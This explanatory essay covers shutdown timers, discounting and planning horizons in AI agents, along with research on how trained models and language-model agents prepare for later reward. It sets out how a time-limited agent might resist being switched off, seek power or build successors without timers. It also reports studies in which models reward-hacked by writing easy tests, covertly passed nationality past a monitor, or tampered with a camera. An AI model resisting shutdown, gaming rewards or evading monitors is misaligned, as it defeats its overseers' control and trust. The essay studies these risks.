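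Suppose the task lasts T steps and earns between 0 and 1 point per step, so the agent can earn at most T points. Set the penalty at kT points, where k is greater than 1. An agent that is certain to shut down scores at least 0. An agent that has a probability p of still running scores at most

T − pkT

which is less than 0 if p is greater than 1/k. The best policy therefore leaves the agent running with a probability of at most 1/k. With k = 1,000, it shuts down in time with a probability of at least 99.9%, provided that some available plan makes shutdown certain.

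Discounting weakens the penalty because the penalty comes last. If T is 100 and γ is 0.95 per step, the penalty has only about 0.6% of its full weight when viewed from the start, while the task is worth up to about 20 points. To get the same guarantee, the designers would need a penalty of about 3,400k points instead of 100k. The agent also has to prepare for its own shutdown. If closing down takes five steps, it must begin at least five steps before the limit.

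A shutdown timer solves an easier problem than a shutdown switch. An agent that expects somebody to press a switch may try to prevent or cause the press, depending on which outcome gives it more utility. It can't change when a set date arrives. If its utility function penalizes running past the true shutdown time, it also has no reason to tamper with its clock. However, the timer doesn't make the agent accept correction. An agent with an hour left on its task still has a reason to stop people from switching it off during that hour.

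A time limit reduces what an agent can gain from power. Suppose a robot has 10 minutes to fold laundry, and taking over the world would need at least a day. The robot has no reason to try, because the attempt would use up folding time and bring no benefit before the limit. It might still take smaller steps to protect itself. If it could make itself safe from being switched off in 2 minutes, it would lose a fifth of its folding time, which is worthwhile if it otherwise has more than a 20% chance of being switched off before it folds anything. If the danger is instead spread evenly over the 10 minutes, the chance of being switched off has to be above about 59%, because the robot would get some folding done before an interruption and could also be interrupted while making itself safe.

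A longer task lowers this threshold. If the robot had to fold laundry for ten years without a break, it would gain by spending a whole day on its safety even if the risk of an early shutdown were only 0.03%. With no time limit and no discounting, almost any risk would justify the effort.

### Objections to the timer

One objection is that the robot may deal with agents that have no time limit. Somebody might help it fold laundry now in return for work that benefits them years later. The robot could also build a long-lasting machine to gather resources, and promise those resources to whoever helps it in the next 10 minutes. Supporters of the timer accept this objection. The timer removes the reasons for seeking power that come from the robot's own long future, but other agents can still give it reasons to seek power.

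Imitation raises a similar difficulty. If the robot's task is to behave as a person would, and people save money and seek promotion, then the robot is rewarded during those 10 minutes partly for taking steps towards long-term power. The timer doesn't create this incentive, but it doesn't remove it either, because the incentive is part of the task. To remove it, the designers would have to choose a different task.

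A series of short-lived agents might also prepare for one another. Suppose a firm uses a new copy of a trading program each day. An ordinary day's trading earns 10. A copy that spends part of its day setting up deals for the next copy earns 8 but adds 5 to its successor's earnings. The usual reply is that today's copy gains nothing from tomorrow's profits. It can take the 5 it inherited and earn 10 from ordinary trading, for a total of 15, and its successor can't punish it.

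That reply holds for a copy that maximises its own day's profit. But the firm might choose between programs by running each for 100 days and comparing average daily profits. A program that always prepares for the next copy would earn about 13 a day, while one that never does would earn 10. The firm would select the program that prepares, even though the firm scores only one-day profits. To keep the time limit effective, the firm would have to judge each copy without letting it benefit from what earlier copies of the same program did.

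Building a successor takes effort, so an agent with a time limit has reason to build one only if it will help before the agent's own time runs out. But the agent has no reason to give that successor a time limit. If a faster folding machine would help a robot finish its work, whether the machine stops afterwards makes no difference to the robot's objective, so the robot might leave out the timer because that was easier. A penalty for any successor still running when the robot's time runs out would give it a reason to include the timer, but the designers would then have to define what counts as a successor.

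If the robot isn't sure what time it is, or whether it has really shut down, the penalty itself can give it a reason to seek power. It may want a helper that can finish the job after it stops. Suppose it earns a point for each minute of folding, so the task is worth 10 points, and its off switch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing.

| Size of the penalty | Expected loss if the switch may fail | Folding time it would give up to remove the risk |
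|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the task's value | 0.1 points | 6 seconds |
| 1,000,000 times the task's value | 100 points | all 10 minutes |

A larger penalty makes the agent more determined to shut down, but also more willing to take extreme measures to ensure that it does. Supporters reply that with a moderate penalty the remaining risk is too small to justify building a helper. Critics answer that an agent that finishes its task early has no other use for its time, so even a tiny gain would be worth pursuing. One suggested remedy is to let the agent settle for a good enough score and then use as little energy as possible. A reliable outside clock would also help, such as a space probe that sends out the time with a digital signature the agent couldn't forge. However, this wouldn't tell the agent whether its off switch had worked.

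The timer is useful only for tasks that fit within the limit, and a safe limit depends on what the agent can do. A very capable agent could cause great damage in a few hours. An agent with enough time and ability to save the world would also have enough to take control of it. People can get longer-term work from a short-sighted agent by scoring each action on its likely long-term value. The agent can then act well without planning ahead, much as a one-day window was long enough for the factory agent when it knew the true value of each position. But if the scores came from a perfect long-term planner, the agent would behave exactly like that planner, and the designers would have to trust the planner's goals.

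All of this assumes that the agent maximises the utility function its designers wrote. Solving the finite-horizon Bellman equation exactly would ensure that, but this isn't practical for an agent with many possible observations and actions. Designers would have to train the agent instead, and training might produce a policy with a different goal. For example, its goal might be to fold laundry with no time limit, and it might shut down after 10 minutes only because it did so in every training run. In an unfamiliar situation, it might then keep folding after 10 minutes. Supporters of the timer have no general reply to this objection and treat it as an unsolved problem for all trained agents.

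## Whether trained systems prepare for later reward

The agents in earlier sections work out the best plan for a stated objective. Most modern AI systems get their behaviour from training instead. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than usual. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later reward counts in favour of an earlier action, and with γ = 0 later reward doesn't count.

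A program trained with γ = 0.95 may not behave like an agent that discounts the future by 5% a step. *Decoupling Time and Risk* notes that researchers usually treat the discount factor as fixed or as a setting to tune. Lower values reduce the noise from distant rewards and make learning more stable, so researchers may have chosen the value because it made training work, not because they wanted the program to be that patient.

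Training may also give a program a habit instead of a preference, like the laundry robot that might shut down only because it did so in every training run. If a factory program always trained with the deadline on day 100, it may have learned only to start building on day 80. If the deadline then moved to day 150, it would still start on day 80, while a program that had learned to weigh cups against paperclips would start on day 130.

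A short training horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) can still write coherent paragraphs.

### Discounting in video games

The discount factor should affect behaviour most directly in programs that estimate each action's discounted value and take the action with the highest estimate. *Decoupling Time and Risk* tests such programs with hyperbolic discounting, under which each further step of delay matters less than the one before.

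The paper compares two methods of approximating this. Both learn values for several exponential discount factors and combine them. The older method uses the same weights at every step, as if each moment were the start of the game, so it is time-inconsistent. The new method shifts weight towards the higher discount factors as the game goes on, so the program keeps the preferences it had at the start.

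The researchers trained both programs on 50 Atari games, with 40 million frames of play and three runs per game. The time-consistent program did better in 39 games, with an average improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. It also did considerably better than a time-inconsistent program that was given the time, so access to the time doesn't explain the difference.

These figures measure how well the programs played, not when they began to prepare. The time-consistent program also becomes more patient during a game, while the other stays as impatient as it was on the first step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from patience rather than consistency.

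Another experiment in the paper comes closer to preparation. A simulated investor could buy one goal for 100 halfway through and another for 150 at the end, and chose among 15 portfolios along the way. If the goals were equally valuable, the investor bought whatever it could afford. If the later goal was twice as valuable and there were 30 periods, an investor trained with hyperbolic discounting was much more likely to buy the early goal than one trained with exponential discounting. Here the discount function used in training did affect how long the investor saved. The effect was weaker in risk-averse investors, which tended to buy a goal as soon as they could.

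### Training without later reward

MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, shortens the training horizon so that only the reward for the current step reinforces an action, as with γ = 0. That reward can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. Like the rewards for building in an earlier section, this estimate can get a short-sighted learner to prepare, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

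Farquhar and colleagues aimed to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Some reward hacking requires preparation, an early step that makes the later reward easier to get. They looked for this in three environments. In two of them, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model took two steps per task, and both training methods used the same rewards.

In the coding environment, the model first wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy, which made the second reward easier to earn. Its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

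In the loan environment, the model summarised an application, then decided on the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always indicated the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality indirectly, without triggering the monitor, and scored higher than should have been possible without that information. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and the change had little effect on it.

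The third environment was a simple grid in which a program earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. It could score with two boxes instead of one if it first interfered with a camera. The second point offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. A program that looked one step ahead, guided by accurate approval, did the task as intended. Programs that looked further ahead were more likely to interfere with the camera. With less accurate approval, a program needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without interference.

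In all three environments, the unwanted preparation appeared when later reward could reinforce the earlier step, and MONA prevented it, as the theory predicts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now.

The result depends on what the approval is based on. In one variation of the loan task, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the outcome of that decision determined the approval for the summary. The indirect use of nationality returned, even though training still used a one-step horizon, because the first step's reward now depended on the later outcome.

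The model's existing habits also mattered. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality only indirectly. The researchers think this was because it already tended not to mention nationality before training, which affected what it tried during training.

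Two-step tasks provide limited evidence about long plans. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the model will behave. If developers succeed in giving a model a certain character, it might carry out multi-step reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

### Preparing for later words

Researchers can also study this question in language models, because they can examine the models' internal computations. When a model processes a token, it produces internal results that it can use again at later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why these results might be useful later. In "pre-caching", the model prepares for later tokens by computing something that it doesn't need for the current token but may need later. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation,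 the model computes only what it needs for the current token, and this happens to be useful again without any preparation.

Standard training can encourage pre-caching because it adjusts the computations at each token partly to reduce errors on later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained some models without the adjustments for later tokens and measured how much worse those models predicted text.

The first test was an artificial task that favoured preparation. At each step, a model had either to repeat the current number or to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add the results. Computing the function for each number as it arrives is easier than computing it for all ten at once. Even when only 1% of steps required the sum, so that each stored result had about a 90% chance of never being needed, the ordinary model prepared. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10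 for the model trained without the adjustments and 1.26 for one that always answered zero.

In ordinary text, the effect was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a prediction error of 3.28 with standard training and 3.40 without the adjustments that prepare for later tokens. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so this preparation, called pre-caching, accounted for only about 6% of the benefit of using earlier tokens. The model trained without pre-caching did better at the start of a text, when it could devote all its computation to the next token, but it soon fell behind.

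Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters. Today's leading models are much more capable than any they tested, so the GPT-2 figure is weak evidence about them.

A model's internal state can predict its later words even if the model didn't prepare for them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a simple predictor to predict up to five later tokens from the internal state of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. Pre-cached features, which the model computes for use at later tokens, contributed less to these predictions than features that served the current token. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, in which features computed for the current token also happen to be useful for later ones.

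### Planning a rhyme

Changing a model's internal state and observing what it writes gives stronger evidence. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated an internal feature for "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote a line leading up to that word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". When they inserted a different planned word in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. The model was working back from the end of the line, much as the factory agent works back from its deadline. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the alternative improvising, where a model chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

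Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required evidence that a model's internal representation of a later word both caused the model to write that word and shaped the words before it. In one task, the model had to write "an" instead of "a" because the next word would be "accountant". The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the later word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped even some models that usually failed.

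Rhymes were harder for the models. The larger ones completed couplets with a rhyme more than half the time and often identified the rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the line around it. *What's the plan?* (2026), which also requires both kinds of evidence, reports planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two results are hard to reconcile fully. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning when they steered a model towards a chosen word in prose, so the results may depend partly on whether researchers induce a model to plan or wait for it to do so.

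How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on strings from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens. Models trained to find paths carried much more information about later tokens, even when they were trained to predict only one token at a time.

### What language models say about waiting

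Researchers can also ask language models to choose between rewards at different times, as they do with people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports models' answers to a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices. The answers implied hyperbolic discount rates below 0.005 a day, compared with about 0.013 for people. A reward 100 days away keeps about 43% of its value at the human rate and at least 67% at the models' rates.

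These preferences weren't stable. Asking a 4-billion-parameter model to reason step by step made it more biased towards the present, but the same request made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. The researchers could also make the smaller model favour long-term options without further training, by changing its internal activity as it ran.

They then tested whether models accounted for a deadline. A model could choose $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B nevertheless chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time, depending mostly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of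 the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

Such answers don't show whether a model would give up anything for a later reward. The model loses nothing by choosing an imaginary $500,000, and it doesn't have to carry out a plan for ten years.

### What language-model agents do

There is little direct evidence on when language-model agents start preparing for a known date. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests something close to this by giving an agent $1 million and 500 days to run a simulated software company. The agent's score depends only on its cash at the end. Advertising and research cost money immediately, but the resulting revenue can take weeks to arrive. As in the workshop example, the agent should invest early and stop when there is too little time left for an investment to pay off.

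Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8's with $2.4 million. A fixed-rule program made $15.8 million, although the researchers had chosen its settings by trying many in the simulation.

The three successful models timed their investments differently. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base early, then switched to collecting revenue and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster and had wound down its customer base by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller number of customers into the final week. On day 469, it forecast that weekly operating spending would fall from $35,000 to $14,000 over the next few weeks. Such a reduction makes sense when the company's condition after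 day 500 has no value.

An agent could also get the timing right by luck, so one good run is weak evidence that it plans reliably. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents so, none of the models they tested finished with more than its starting cash. The agents may have made investments that had no time to pay off, but the researchers compared final cash, not when the agents stopped investing.

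*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) compares what agents write with what they do. The agents buy fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, customers who don't receive their full orders buy less in later weeks. An agent can protect those later sales by paying more now for emergency supplies.

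Of the 16 models in the study, only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. In nine models examined more closely, agents often failed to act on their own notes.

| What the agent wrote | Cases | Cases in which it acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of demand for a product | 136 | 29 stocked at least 60% of the forecast |
| A note to restock, by GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 3 raised orders |
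| A note to restock, by GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 5 raised orders |
| That its own shortfalls had reduced later orders | 69 | 12 protected all customers within three days |

When Bansal and colleagues replayed the restocking cases with the orders the agents had proposed, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales. Buying less than the forecast can be sensible when food spoils and cash is limited, but in these cases the agents had identified a worthwhile preparation and usually hadn't carried it out. The delay therefore doesn't by itself show that they put little value on the future.

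Some agents prepared early. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had protected all of its customers' orders, and GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5% of its customers' orders. In one run, Argon protected two customers' orders on day 2, saw by day 10 that orders from the other four had roughly halved, and protected their orders too the same morning. But over the rest of the 90 days, none of the nine models reliably increased its protection more when shortfalls reduced later orders than when they didn't.

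Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on situations from earlier runs and tested it on a business it hadn't seen. After training, it withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Its ability to recognise that empty shelves hide lost sales barely changed, from 84.7% to 85.6%. Training therefore improved the model's ability to keep to a preparation more than its ability to see why one was needed. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the gain is uncertain because the standard error was $1,133. The model still bought too little stock early in the quarter, so it relied on expensive emergency supplies to protect its customers.
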